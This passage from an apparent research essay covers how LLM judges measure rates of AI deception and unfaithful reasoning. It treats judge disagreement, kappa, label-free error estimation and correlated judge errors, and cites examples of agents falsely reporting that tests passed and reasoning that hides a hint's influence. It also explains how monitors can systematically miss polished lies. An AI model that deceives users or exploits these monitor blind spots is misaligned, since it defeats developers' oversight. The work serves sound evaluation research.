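The scoring rule also affects the measured rate. A transcript fails if it violates a single criterion, so the chance of a false alarm grows with the number of criteria, much as a model's chances to misbehave grow with the number of turns in a conversation. If a judge wrongly flags each of ten applicable criteria 2% of the time, independently, it fails 18% of honest transcripts, which is as large as the share of non-compliant transcripts at baseline. Real errors are unlikely to be independent, and not every criterion applies to every transcript, but the example shows that a more detailed rubric can make a model look worse when its behaviour hasn't changed.

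Not every rate is this sensitive. Fogliato and colleagues ran similar checks on three other concepts. For a chatbot's responses to people in crisis, the rate differed by more than 30 points between the worst kind of scenario and a natural mixture of scenarios. For guessing users' sensitive characteristics, no change they tried moved the overall rate by more than about six points. Evaluators therefore can't tell whether a rate is fragile or robust without trying some alternatives.

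### Rankings that depend on the judge

Fogliato and colleagues then ran the 120 scenarios on two more target models and had all three judges score every transcript. The table gives the compliance rates.

| Target model | GPT-5.5 as judge | Opus 4.7 as judge | Grok 4.3 as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 82% | 80% | 95% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 64% | 97% | 99% |
| Grok 4.3 | 50% | 67% | 97% |

No ranking of the three target models holds under all three judges. The last column is weak evidence for this because Grok 4.3 flagged only 11 of the 360 transcripts, so the models differ there by only a few cases. But the other two judges disagree about GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 by margins too large to be chance. With GPT-5.5 as judge, GPT-5.5 is 18 points more compliant than Opus 4.7, and with Opus 4.7 as judge, it is 17 points less compliant. Each of these judges rates its own model above the other's,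 and errors that differ between target models could produce such a reversal. Both judges put Grok 4.3 last by at least 13 points, so that result is better supported.

The criterion on which the models did worst changed with the judge, so it is not a reliable guide to each model's weak spot. All three models did worst on false assertions when GPT-5.5 was the judge, and on giving in to repeated pressure from the user when Grok 4.3 was. When GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 both flagged a transcript, they mostly cited the same violations. They disagreed mainly about which transcripts to flag.

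The choice of judge doesn't always matter this much. *Disentangling Language Roles in Multilingual LLM Task Execution* (2026) reports that replacing the judge left a ranking of 20 models almost unchanged, with a correlation of 0.981. That benchmark tests whether models carry out instructions that involve several languages. Part of its score comes from automatic checks that use no judge, which limits how much the judge can affect the result.

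### Agreement beyond chance

On GPT-5.5's transcripts, the GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 judges reported rates only two points apart, yet they gave different verdicts on 26 of the 120. The reported figures imply these counts:

| | Opus 4.7 flags | Opus 4.7 does not flag |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 flags | 10 | 12 |
| GPT-5.5 does not flag | 14 | 84 |

The judges agree on 94 transcripts, or 78%, which sounds fairly good. But most transcripts are unflagged, so two judges would often agree even if they picked transcripts at random. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

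κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each judge flags. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. GPT-5.5 flags 22 of the 120 transcripts and Opus 4.7 flags 24, so

pₑ = (22/120)(24/120) + (98/120)(96/120) = 0.69

κ = (0.783 − 0.69) / (1 − 0.69) ≈ 0.30

A common convention calls anything from 0.21 to 0.40 "fair". The two judges flagged ten transcripts in common, compared with about four expected from random flagging, so their criteria for deception overlap somewhat. But most of the GPT-5.5 transcripts that one judge flagged were not flagged by the other.

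This difference between agreement and kappa is common in safety testing, where one verdict usually dominates. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports that safety judges are reasonably consistent with themselves but disagree substantially with each other, and that raw agreement can hide the disagreement between judges.

Two judges can be equally accurate and still report different rates. Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, compared ten models as judges of whether answers to questions were correct. Changes to the judge's design rarely affected its accuracy, but detailed instructions reduced leniency by 28.9 percentage points, and switching models changed it by up to 56.1. If a stricter judge accepts fewer wrong answers but rejects more right ones by about the same number, the rate it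 reports can change while its accuracy stays about the same.

### Three classifiers on the same reasoning

The largest demonstration of this effect concerns whether models' written reasoning gives the real reasons for their answers. In *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, Young (2026) used a test in which 12 openly available models answered multiple-choice questions with and without a hint towards a wrong answer, such as a suggestion from a professor or a hint hidden in the question's metadata. Models switched to the hinted answer in 10,276 cases. Young then checked whether the written reasoning in those cases acknowledged the hint, which is one meaning of "faithful" reasoning.

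Three classifiers labelled the same 10,276 pieces of reasoning as faithful or unfaithful. The first used 38 text patterns that look for phrases such as "the professor suggested", and it labelled 74.4% faithful. The second used the same patterns but passed any case they didn't match to three language models, which decided by majority vote. It labelled 82.6% faithful. The third, Claude Sonnet 4, judged whether the reasoning presented the hint as a reason for the answer, and labelled 69.7% faithful.

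The differences were much larger for some models. Qwen3.5-27B ranked first of the 12 under the second classifier, at 98.9%, and seventh under Sonnet 4, at 68.3%. OLMo-3.1-32B rose from ninth to third. The two rankings were still related, with a correlation of 0.67, and the same model came last in both.

Young found that the classifiers measured different things. If a model writes that the professor suggested B and that its own careful analysis also led to B, the text patterns classify the response as faithful because it mentions the hint. Sonnet 4 classifies it as unfaithful because the model presents its own analysis as the reason. A developer would need the text patterns' result to know whether a human reader would learn about the hint, and Sonnet 4's to know whether the model admits relying on it.

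Kappa between the second classifier and Sonnet 4 ranged from 0.06 for hints that appeal to a person's opinion to 0.42 for hints about how a grader will score the answer. The 0.06 is low because Sonnet 4 consistently applied a stricter standard. Among the 2,034 cases with opinion hints, the second classifier called 883 faithful that Sonnet 4 called unfaithful, and the reverse happened only twice. Given how many cases each classifier called faithful, kappa could not have exceeded about 0.064 even if the second classifier had agreed on every case that Sonnet 4 called faithful.

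For metadata hints, the disagreement ran in both directions, with 151 cases one way and 297 the other. Kappa was 0.36 when it could have reached about 0.79, so strictness alone can't explain the gap. In one example, a model wrote that an answer seemed "most consistent with the expected format", and Sonnet 4 took this as acknowledging the metadata. Young considers both readings defensible, but Sonnet 4's looks more like a mistake. He had no human labels to check it against.

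### When people have no single right answer

Human labels are less helpful when a labeller could reasonably give more than one answer. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, distinguish two causes. An item is ambiguous if context is missing, and a definition is vague if it doesn't settle the case. Suppose an agent reports that "the tests pass" after running only the quick ones. A labeller may be unsure whether that is deceptive because the item doesn't show what the user had asked for, or because the definition doesn't specify how large an omission has to be to count.

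Most labelling schemes force people to choose one answer, which loses information. Suppose a transcript gets as many votes for "deceptive" as for "not deceptive". Half the labellers may be sure it is deceptive and half sure it isn't, or all of them may think either answer is reasonable and choose at random. The votes would look the same in both cases. Guerdan and colleagues prove that forced choices can't reveal which answers people found reasonable unless the instructions specify how to choose when more than one seems reasonable.

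This affects which judge an evaluator selects. When eight judges rated comments for toxicity, Claude Sonnet 3.5 agreed best with people's forced choices, and Mistral Small came seventh. When Guerdan and colleagues instead compared the judges with all the answers people might find reasonable, Mistral Small came first, and Sonnet 3.5 matched human decisions 30% less well. But they had only people's forced choices, so they had to assume how often someone who answered "not toxic" would also have accepted "toxic". The experiment shows that the best judge can change under plausible assumptions, but not that Mistral Small is the best.

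They recommend that evaluators add a "maybe" option with clear instructions for using it, or ask people to mark every answer that could reasonably apply. When forced-choice answers already existed, collecting both kinds of answer for about 100 items recovered most of the benefit in their experiments. An evaluator could then report two rates for deception, one counting only the transcripts where no other verdict is reasonable and another that also includes the debatable ones.

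Debatable cases may be less common when the definition is precise. For *SWE-DeceptionBench* (2026), which tests deception in software work, two researchers independently labelled 100 responses using written criteria. Before settling their differences, they agreed on 92% of responses for one kind of deception and 90% for the other. Outsiders who had only the criteria might agree less often, but the result is evidence against the idea that deception is too vague to measure.

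### Different definitions or mistaken judges

A critic could object that this argument avoids the question, since a developer who asks how often a model deceives people is told that it depends on what "deceives" means. Two judges may disagree because they apply different definitions, each with its own true rate, or because one of them judges poorly. Evaluators who always assume the first explanation would never conclude that a judge had made a mistake.

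Wallach and colleagues offer a way to start separating faults in an instrument from differences in definition. If two instruments use the same definition and give different results, at least one of them is at fault. If they use different definitions, the cause could be the definitions or the instruments. Fogliato and colleagues gave all their judges the same definition, so by this rule the judges' disagreement is a fault in the judging. But they conclude that the judges place "the boundary of deception in different places", which sounds like a difference in definition.

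Both descriptions can be right, because even a written definition requires judgment to apply. ASSERT's definition counts only misrepresentations that would matter to the user, and two careful readers could disagree about what matters. Opus 4.7 more often flagged mild concessions to a persistent user, while GPT-5.5 more often flagged literal factual errors.

The evaluator could test this directly by stating in the definition whether a mild concession counts, then having both judges score the same transcripts again. If their verdicts converge, they had been interpreting the unstated point differently, and the evaluator can report a rate for each version of the definition. If they still disagree on the same transcripts, at least one judge isn't following the instructions. Fogliato and colleagues expect that judges would agree more under a more prescriptive rubric, though their agreement would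 reflect the choices written into the rubric. They did try a looser rubric, replacing the ten criteria with a single overall verdict, and GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 still disagreed on 20 transcripts.

To test whether a judge makes plain mistakes, evaluators need transcripts that should get the same verdict under every reading of the definition. One of ASSERT's examples is a model that writes "I ran the code and the tests passed" when the transcript shows that no code ran. Researchers could insert statements like this into some transcripts, leave matched copies unchanged and count each judge's errors. Grok 4.3 would be the obvious judge to test first, because it flagged only 11 of 360 transcripts. If it missed most of the inserted statements, its 95% figure for GPT-5.5 would be a mistake rather than the true rate under a lenient definition.

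Repeating the judging also helps separate noise from differences of definition. GPT-5.5's overall rate barely changed over five more calls, but a judge can flag different transcripts each time and still produce the same rate. Any of the 26 disagreements that come and go between calls are noise. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) reports a more mundane error, in which Claude Haiku 4.5 sometimes produced badly formatted verdicts and the scoring program counted them as "no lie".

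*VariErr NLI* (2024) used a further test to find errors in human labels. Four people labelled pairs of sentences by whether one follows from the other, and explained each label. They then judged whether each explanation, including their own, was valid. A label counted as an error only if nobody who had given it still stood by their explanation. *EVADE* (2025) extends the approach by having language models write and check the explanations. The two readers of the coffee agent's conversations could likewise explain and review the defects that only one of them found. The test may work less well for language-model judges, because a model that changes its verdict after reading another's reasons may only be deferring to them.

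The most likely outcome is some of each. Where the variation comes from different definitions, each definition still has its own true rate. The statistical corrections for a judge's errors work for every definition, but each one needs its own human labels, which makes an already expensive process more expensive.

### Reporting a range

Young recommends reporting the range from several classifiers, such as 69.7% to 82.6%, instead of a single figure. Fogliato and colleagues draw on a similar practice called multiverse analysis, in which researchers repeat an analysis under every reasonable combination of choices and check whether the conclusion holds.

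A range shows how much the choices affect the rate and gives readers a rough test for comparisons. Fogliato and colleagues suggest that a difference between two models should probably not determine whether one is released if it is smaller than the shift caused by reasonable alternative choices. In their data, changing the judge moved Opus 4.7's rate from 64% to 99%, so an 18-point lead for GPT-5.5 under one judge shouldn't influence that decision much.

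But such a range is not a confidence interval, and the true rate may lie outside it. If all the judges miss the same subtle omissions, every figure in the range is too favourable to the model. The width also depends on which judges the evaluator includes. GPT-5.5's range across the three judges is 80% to 95%, but without Grok 4.3 it is 80% to 82%. Adding several near-identical judges would make a result look robust without testing it much.

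So somebody has to decide which choices are defensible, and Fogliato and colleagues acknowledge that this is "itself a substantive choice". Evidence can partly settle which judges are defensible. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception* describes re-scoring the same stored transcripts with several judges and comparing each judge with human labels. The two judges that met a set standard of agreement gave fairly similar rates, while those below it sometimes differed much more. The main comparisons, such as that models deceive more when instructed to, held under every judge. Setting such a standard before seeing the target models' results lets an evaluator exclude unreliable judges and prevents them from excluding a judge because they dislike the rate it gives.

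Evidence can't settle which definition to use. Wallach and colleagues want users, policymakers and the people a behaviour affects to help decide, because they may notice things that engineers miss. In their own work on demeaning language, they had left out calling people with disabilities "inspirational". Chouldechova and colleagues say their framework gives no guidance on what to measure or what decisions the results should inform. In practice, whoever runs the test usually chooses the definition, and that is often the developer, who has an interest in a low rate. A company that relies on an agent's reports will want misleading omissions to count whatever the agent intended, but a researcher looking for models that scheme against their developers needs a definition that includes intent, which ASSERT's definition leaves out.

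## Can a judge's errors be estimated with no labels at all?

The statistical corrections depend on human labels, and every new definition of a behaviour needs its own set. Evaluators could save most of that work if they could estimate how often each judge errs from the pattern of agreement among several judges. Epidemiologists have used such methods since around 1980 for diseases that no test detects with certainty. The methods work with as few as three judges if the judges make their mistakes independently, but language models mostly do not.

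### Counting the unknowns

A single judge gives us only the share of transcripts it flags, which depends on three unknowns: the prevalence, the judge's sensitivity and its specificity. If a judge flags 17% of transcripts, it could be perfect and the behaviour could occur in 17% of them, or the behaviour could never occur and every flag could be a false alarm. Having the judge read more transcripts would make the 17% figure more precise, but it wouldn't tell us which explanation is right.

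Two judges give us three numbers: how many transcripts both flag, how many only the first flags, and how many only the second flags. That isn't enough to determine the five unknowns, which are the true rate and each judge's miss and false-alarm rates. Take the two people who read 80 of the coffee agent's conversations. Both found defects in eight, one reader alone in seven more, and the other alone in one more. If their errors were independent, these counts are equally consistent with about 17 defective conversations, assuming neither reader ever raised a false alarm, and with about eight, assuming neither ever missed a defect.

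Three judges can produce eight patterns of verdicts. Because the total is fixed, only seven of the eight counts are free to vary, which matches the number of unknowns: the prevalence, three sensitivities and three specificities. *A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals* gives the same count for three medical tests. A. P. Dawid and A. M. Skene published a general method for estimating observers' error rates in this way in 1979.

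In an invented case, the behaviour occurs in 10% of 10,000 transcripts, and each of three judges has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%.

| Judges flagging the transcript | Behaviour present | Behaviour absent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 512 | 9 | 521 |
| 2 | 384 | 243 | 627 |
| 1 | 96 | 2,187 | 2,283 |
| 0 | 8 | 6,561 | 6,569 |

The evaluator sees only the totals and which judges raised each flag. Among transcripts with the same true status, independent judges agree only as often as chance predicts. Any extra agreement across the whole set must therefore come from the truth. For two judges that flag shares m₁ and m₂ of the transcripts,

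P(both flag) − m₁m₂ = r(1 − r)J₁J₂

where r is the prevalence and J is Youden's J, as before. Each judge here flags 17% of transcripts. Any two of them jointly flag 7.3%, while chance would give 2.89%, so the extra agreement is 4.41%.

A three-way version of the same quantity separates r from J. Let dᵢ be 1 − mᵢ if judge i flags a transcript and −mᵢ if it doesn't. Then

average of d₁d₂d₃ = r(1 − r)(1 − 2r)J₁J₂J₃

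which is 0.0247 in the example. Squaring this and dividing by the product of the three pairwise figures cancels every J and leaves (1 − 2r)² / (r(1 − r)) = 7.11. The solutions are r = 10% and r = 90%. Taking 10% gives a J of 0.7, and from there a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%, all without a single label.

The 90% solution fits the counts equally well. In this solution, nine transcripts in ten show the behaviour, and each judge has a sensitivity of 10% and a specificity of 20%, so its verdicts are usually wrong. The evaluator has to rule this solution out by assuming that the judges do better than chance.

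S. L. Hui and S. D. Walter showed in 1980 that two tests can be enough to estimate their error rates without labels if both are applied to two populations, which gives six counts for six unknowns. *Comparison of Two Rift Valley Fever Serological Tests in Cameroonian Cattle Populations* lists the conditions: the prevalence differs between the populations, each test is equally accurate in both, and the tests err independently. An evaluator could try this with transcripts from an ordinary model and from a model organism. But a model organism's misbehaviour is often blatant, so a judge would probably catch more of it, which would break the second condition.

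### Asking one judge ten times

The easiest way to collect several verdicts is to ask the same judge repeatedly, since a language model's answers vary from run to run. Zhang and Martinez (2025), in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, tested whether such verdicts are independent. Seven openly available models judged whether answers to reasoning questions matched a reference answer. Each model judged 250 items ten times with each of three versions of the prompt, giving 52,500 verdicts in all. People had already labelled the items, so the researchers could check the results.

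Repeated verdicts on the same item turned out to be strongly correlated. If ρ is the correlation between two verdicts on items with the same true label, N verdicts carry as much information as

N_eff = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

independent ones. On the 150 items from a balanced set, half right and half wrong, ρ ranged from 0.50 to 0.93, so ten verdicts were worth between 1.07 and 1.81. More verdicts barely help, because N_eff can never exceed 1/ρ. At a correlation of 0.8, ten verdicts are worth 1.22 and a million are worth 1.25. A judge that misreads an item once usually misreads it again.

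The standard label-free method fails here because it treats the ten verdicts on each item as independent. Zhang and Martinez applied it in 42 settings, one for each combination of model, prompt and item set. Its 95% intervals for the false acceptance rate (how often a judge accepts a wrong answer) missed the benchmark's value in all 42. It also underestimated the judge's total error, the sum of the false acceptance and false rejection rates, every time, typically by 31 percentage points. Most items got either no acceptances or ten. If the verdicts were independent, only a very accurate judge would be so consistent, so the method estimates a very low error rate.

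Their repair, the beta-binomial model, allows some items to be harder than others. The standard method assumes that a judge has the same chance of flagging every transcript that shows the behaviour. In the new model, each transcript has its own chance p of a flag, drawn from a beta distribution, which is a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. Its mean μ is the sensitivity if the behaviour is present and the false alarm rate if it is absent, and its variance is

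μ(1 − μ)ρ

This is the same as the standard method when ρ is zero. When ρ is near one, the judge flags some transcripts almost every time and others almost never, and those it almost always flags can include transcripts that don't show the behaviour. Ten flags out of ten are then much weaker evidence that the behaviour occurred.

The beta-binomial model has one more unknown than the standard method, and it needs five verdicts per transcript instead of three. With N verdicts per transcript, the evaluator counts how many transcripts got 0, 1, 2 and so on up to N flags, which gives N free numbers. Four verdicts therefore give four equations for the four unknowns (r, s, c and ρ), but these equations can have two solutions. In one example from Zhang and Martinez, a prevalence of 50% and a false acceptance rate of 15% produce exactly the same counts as a prevalence of about 25% and a false acceptance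 rate of about 38%.

The proof that five are enough uses the averages of p, p², p³ and so on, which the counts determine up to the Nth power. For any guess at ρ, the proof converts these into the corresponding averages for a simpler distribution that takes only two values, the false alarm rate and the sensitivity. The first three averages determine the two values and how common each is, so the fourth and fifth can be used to test the guess. A wrong ρ can pass the test with the fourth alone, but for almost every combination of true values, only the right ρ passes with both.

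The new model's intervals contained the benchmark's false acceptance rate in 19 of 21 settings on the balanced items. However, they averaged 53 percentage points wide, compared with about 4 for the standard method, so the main improvement is that they show how uncertain the estimates are. In simulations with a true total error of 25%, the model still underestimated the error, at about 15% when the correlation was 0.75 and about 6% when it was 0.9. Many of the correlations measured in real judges were that high.

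Whether the model finds the right prevalence depends mostly on how well the judge separates the two kinds of item.

| Judge's J | Settings | Average error in the estimated prevalence |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.2 | 14 | 33.5 points |
| 0.2 to 0.5 | 5 | 12.0 points |
| 0.5 to 0.8 | 13 | 4.6 points |
| Above 0.8 | 10 | 2.7 points |

The first row follows from the formula for extra agreement, which contains J₁J₂. The extra agreement therefore shrinks with the square of J and vanishes when J is zero. If J is negative, the method returns the mirror-image solution. In a simulation with a true prevalence of 30% and a J of −0.3, it overestimated the prevalence by 30 percentage points.

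Seven of the 42 settings had a J of zero or less, all on hard questions for which the judge had no reference answer. A judge looking for deception is in a position more like these settings than the easier ones. If it flagged frank admissions and passed polished lies, its J would be negative, and nobody could tell this from its verdicts alone. Zhang and Martinez therefore advise estimating J from a small labelled sample before trusting a label-free result, so the method still needs some labels.

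### Panels of different models

Verdicts from different models should be more independent than repeated verdicts from one model, but their errors may still be correlated. *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models* points out that different medical tests often work in similar ways, for instance by measuring the same biomarker, and that all of them may be better at detecting severe cases. The same is likely true of judges, since a subtle deception is hard for any of them to spot.

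*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured the effect with nine models from seven companies. The judges decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. A hundred people had labelled each of the 1,000 sentence pairs, and the majority label counted as correct. The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so by the same formula as before, the nine judges were equivalent to 2.18 independent ones. Adding more judges like these could never raise that number above about 2.6.

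The nine-judge panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge. Independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94%. All nine judges were wrong on 51 items, but if their errors were independent, we would expect fewer than one such item. Even when all nine gave the same answer, that answer was wrong 9.1% of the time.

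Choosing judges from different companies did little to reduce the correlation between their errors. The most correlated pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 0.60, and pairs from the same company were only slightly more correlated than other pairs. Asking the judges to reason step by step made their errors more alike. If these correlations hold for safety transcripts, three judges from three companies, as in Anthropic's *Petri 2.0*, would provide about as much information as 1.7 independent judges.

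A possible weakness of the study is that Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagree, and the majority label for those items may be wrong. But nine judges were still worth only 2.67 independent judges on the items where at least 80% of people agreed, and 1.99 on a different task with fixed correct answers, choosing the better of two responses. Several of the judges, such as GPT-4o, are now old, and newer judges' errors may be less correlated.

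Dawid and Skene's method did little to improve the panel's accuracy. On the main dataset it was right 70.7% of the time, slightly less often than a simple majority vote, and on another it gained 0.8 points over the vote. The method gives more weight to judges that agree with the rest, so judges that share mistakes can look more accurate than they are.

Correlated errors distort the estimate even more when the behaviour is rare. Suppose it occurs in 0.1% of transcripts, and two judges each have a sensitivity of 71% and a false alarm rate of 1%. Both judges would correctly flag about 0.05% of transcripts. If their false alarms have a correlation of 0.39, as the errors in Kohli's panel did, that correlation adds about 0.39 percentage points to the share that both flag. Shared mistakes would then account for roughly eight-ninths of the judges' agreement beyond chance, and a method that assumes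 independent errors would attribute all of it to the behaviour.

Statisticians can build the dependence into the model instead. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) adds a term for how strongly each pair of judges' verdicts depend on each other, and traces the dependence to shared training data, architectures and prompts. But with three judges, the model already has seven unknowns for seven counts, and three more terms make ten unknowns. Larger panels give more counts than unknowns. Nine judges give 511 counts, though many of those verdict patterns will rarely occur in a real test. The analyst also usually has to know which judges depend on which, which is difficult to learn from the verdicts alone.

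*Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models*, a simulation study of medical tests, found that wrongly assuming independence biases the results but is still much better than treating an imperfect test as a gold standard. This advantage can disappear with repeated verdicts from a language model. In Zhang and Martinez's simulations, at a correlation of 0.9, the standard label-free method overestimated the prevalence by 8.4 points, while trusting a single verdict overestimated it by 8.2.

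### Consensus as a substitute for truth

Some researchers give up on recovering the truth and measure a model against other models. Chang, Piff and colleagues (2025), in *EigenBench*, have a group of models judge one another. Two models answer the same question, and a third decides which answer better fits a written list of values, such as "universal kindness". From thousands of such comparisons, the researchers calculate Tᵢⱼ, which is how much judge i favours model j's answers. Model j's score is then

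tⱼ = Σ tᵢTᵢⱼ

so a judge's opinion counts for more if the judge itself has a high score. Google's original method for ranking web pages used the same idea, with links in place of verdicts.

Chang and colleagues tested this method on 15 models' answers to difficult science questions, without giving the judges the answer key. The resulting ranking put 93 of the 105 pairs of models in the right order. On kindness, which has no answer key, the models' judgments differed from people's about as much as people's differed from one another's.

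The science result is impressive, but it assumes that models which answer well also judge well, which suits science questions. Chang and colleagues acknowledge that this varies with the trait, since kind models are probably better at recognising kindness, but plain-spoken models may be no better at recognising plain speech. For deception, the assumption could even be backwards, if a model that is good at deceiving is also good at noticing deception. Scores also depend on which models are in the group. Grok 4 scored above GPT-4.1 on kindness in a group of four models, but below it once two Claude models were added. The method produces only relative scores, so it can't show how often any model is unkind.

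In *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models*, Arbabi and Kerschbaum (2026) use other models as a baseline to detect rules that a company has built into its model, such as avoiding certain subjects. They ask eight models the same questions and measure how far each model's answers are from the rest. For the first measure, they convert each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning and calculate the average distance. For the second, a judge scores each answer for evasiveness and slanted framing, and they subtract the other models' median score.

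On 100 questions about subjects sensitive in China, DeepSeek-R1 on DeepSeek's own service scored six points above its peers on a ten-point scale. The same model on Amazon's servers did not stand out, and neither version stood out on American politics. These contrasts are convincing because they compare a model with itself, so a general difference in style can't explain them.

The distance measure was less reliable. When Arbabi and Kerschbaum tested every model in turn on the American questions, it flagged Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Meta's chatbot as significantly different from the others. The judge-based measure flagged neither, and the researchers attribute both flags to differences in style. They are probably right about Claude. But they also cite a report that Meta's chatbot refused questions about politicians before an election in India, so the chatbot may have been slightly more guarded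 on politics in a way the judges missed. Calling a flag a false positive requires some knowledge of whether the models really differ, and here that knowledge came from two more language models.

A peer comparison also can't detect a behaviour that all the peers share. If every model in the group flattered its users equally, each would be at a distance of zero from the rest. Arbabi and Kerschbaum say that their baseline models are mostly Western and that other baselines might give different results.

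The same problem can arise with judges, as the earlier table can illustrate. Suppose that only 500 of the 10,000 transcripts contain deception, and another 500 contain an obvious joke that each judge mistakes for deception 80% of the time. The judges' verdicts would have the same pattern as before, with 521 transcripts flagged by all three. The label-free calculation would again give a prevalence of 10%, although the true figure is now 5%. The method finds a group of transcripts that the judges treat differently from the rest, but somebody has to read a few of them to learn whether the group is deception, jokes or a mixture.

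### A few labels and many unlabelled transcripts

*Evaluating multiple models using labeled and unlabeled data* (Shanmugam, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2025) introduces SSME, a method that uses both human-labelled and unlabelled items. SSME takes the probabilities that several classifiers assign to each item and assumes that these scores follow a different distribution for each true class. It starts with a rough guess about which class each unlabelled item belongs to. It then repeatedly estimates each class's distribution from the items currently assigned to that class, and uses those distributions to update the probability that each unlabelled item belongs to each class. Items with human labels keep them throughout, which helps match each distribution to the right class.

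With 20 to 100 labelled items and 1,000 unlabelled ones, SSME estimated the classifiers' performance with about a fifth of the error of using the labels alone, and less than half the error of the next best method. The tests covered hospital records, toxic comments, molecules and text. Because SSME models all the scores together, it doesn't require the classifiers' errors to be independent. But it needs labelled examples of each class, and these are scarce for rare behaviours.

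Zhang and Martinez also tried adding labels to the beta-binomial model. Revealing the true label of 10% of items reduced the average error in the prevalence estimate from 12.2 points to 2.7 where J was positive, and from 27.3 to 4.0 where it wasn't. With labels, the model no longer needs the assumption that J is positive, and two verdicts per item are enough. Labels helped most where the judge was poor. Where J was about 0.6 or higher, the label-free estimate was already within 2.5 points on average, and labels changed it little.

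The researchers acknowledge that those gains are too optimistic, because they chose the labelled items so that the share of correct answers among them roughly matched the share in the whole set, which comes close to giving the model the answer. In one test, five to seven labels reduced the error from 28.6 points to 3.0, whereas an estimate based only on six randomly chosen labels would have a standard error of nearly 20 points. In a simulation with random labels, the combined model still did slightly better than prediction-powered inference. But the combined model relies on assumptions about how the judge errs, and Zhang and Martinez recommend prediction-powered inference for anyone who has a random labelled sample and wants only the overall rate.

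### When the human labels are wrong

All of this treats human labels as the truth, but human reviewers have a sensitivity and a specificity too. Choi and colleagues show that reviewers' errors distort a rate in the same way as a judge's do. If the true rate is 1%, and reviewers miss 10% of the transcripts that show the behaviour and wrongly flag 2% of those that don't, they would report a rate of 2.9%.

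Calibrating a judge on these labels measures its agreement with the reviewers, not its accuracy. A perfect judge would flag exactly 1% of transcripts, but it would flag only 31% of those the reviewers labelled positive, so its sensitivity would appear to be 31%. Applying Rogan and Gladen's formula with that figure and the specificity estimated from the same labels would change the judge's rate from the correct 1% to 2.9%.

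Choi and colleagues show that an evaluator who knows the reviewers' error rates can correct for this, but only if the reviewers and the judge err independently given the truth. The same assumption failed for panels of models. It may hold better between people and models, although a convincing lie could fool both the reviewers and the judge.

If nobody knows the reviewers' error rates, one label per transcript can't determine the true rate, for the same reason that one judge's verdicts can't. The evaluator needs several reviewers for each transcript, or an expert to settle the disputed ones. A third reader of the coffee agent's conversations would give the evaluator as many counts as unknowns. The estimate would still be wrong if the readers tended to miss the same defects.

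## Do comparisons between models hold when absolute rates do not?

Evaluators who can't establish a judge's error rate often compare models instead. They may not know how often a model deceives people, but they expect to learn whether it does so more than a rival model or less than its previous version. This works if the judge makes the same errors on every model.

### When the errors cancel

If a judge has the same sensitivity and specificity on models A and B, subtracting one flagged rate from the other removes the effect of false alarms, and what remains is

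m_A − m_B = J(r_A − r_B)

With enough transcripts, any judge with a positive J therefore ranks the models correctly and never exaggerates the gap between them in percentage points. It doesn't preserve ratios, though. A judge that turns true rates of 3% and 6% into 21.8% and 23.6% shows which model has the higher rate but hides that it is twice as high.

If the judge's errors differ between the models, it can report a gap where none exists. For two models with the same true rate r,

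m_A − m_B = r(s_A − s_B) + (1 − r)(c_B − c_A)

The right-hand side is a weighted average of the difference in the judge's sensitivity and the difference in its false alarm rate. A false gap of five points therefore requires the judge's sensitivity or false alarm rate to differ between the models by at least five points. For rare behaviours, almost all the weight is on the difference in false alarm rate.

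### One calibration for several models

Human labels are expensive, so an evaluator may estimate a judge's sensitivity s₀ and specificity c₀ once and use them to correct every model's rate. Ameur and colleagues worked out the error this causes when the judge's true figures on a new model are s* and c*. The new model's flagged rate is r·s* + (1 − r)(1 − c*). Putting that into Rogan and Gladen's formula with the old figures, and subtracting the true rate r, leaves the bias:

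B = [r(s* − s₀) + (1 − r)(c₀ − c*)] / J₀

Suppose model A misbehaves in 10% of cases and model B in 6%. The evaluator calibrated the judge on transcripts like B's and found a sensitivity of 0.8 and a specificity of 0.95. A's transcripts are much longer, and the judge's sensitivity on them is only 0.4.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| True rate | 10% | 6% |
| Judge's actual sensitivity | 0.4 | 0.8 |
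| Judge's actual specificity | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Flagged rate | 8.5% | 9.5% |
| Rate after the shared correction | 4.7% | 6.0% |

A's bias is 0.10 × (0.4 − 0.8) / 0.75, or −5.3 points, which is larger in size than the true gap of four points. In general, A, the worse model, looks better than B whenever B's bias minus A's bias exceeds the true gap between them. In this example, that happens if the judge's sensitivity on A is below 0.5.

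The flagged rates were already in the wrong order, and the shared correction couldn't fix that. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that when both models get the same correction, the specificity terms cancel and the corrected gap is the flagged gap divided by J₀. Since J₀ is at most 1, the correction usually widens the gap, but it can't change its direction unless J₀ is negative. Judging more transcripts would only make the evaluator more confident in the wrong order.

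Asking the judge several times and taking a majority vote may make the comparison less accurate. If the judge has a 40% chance of flagging each of A's bad transcripts, the majority of three independent verdicts would flag only 35% of them. For B, the share would rise from 80% to 90%. If both models' rates were then corrected using the same error rates for the majority vote, A's estimated rate would fall from 4.7% to 3.9%.

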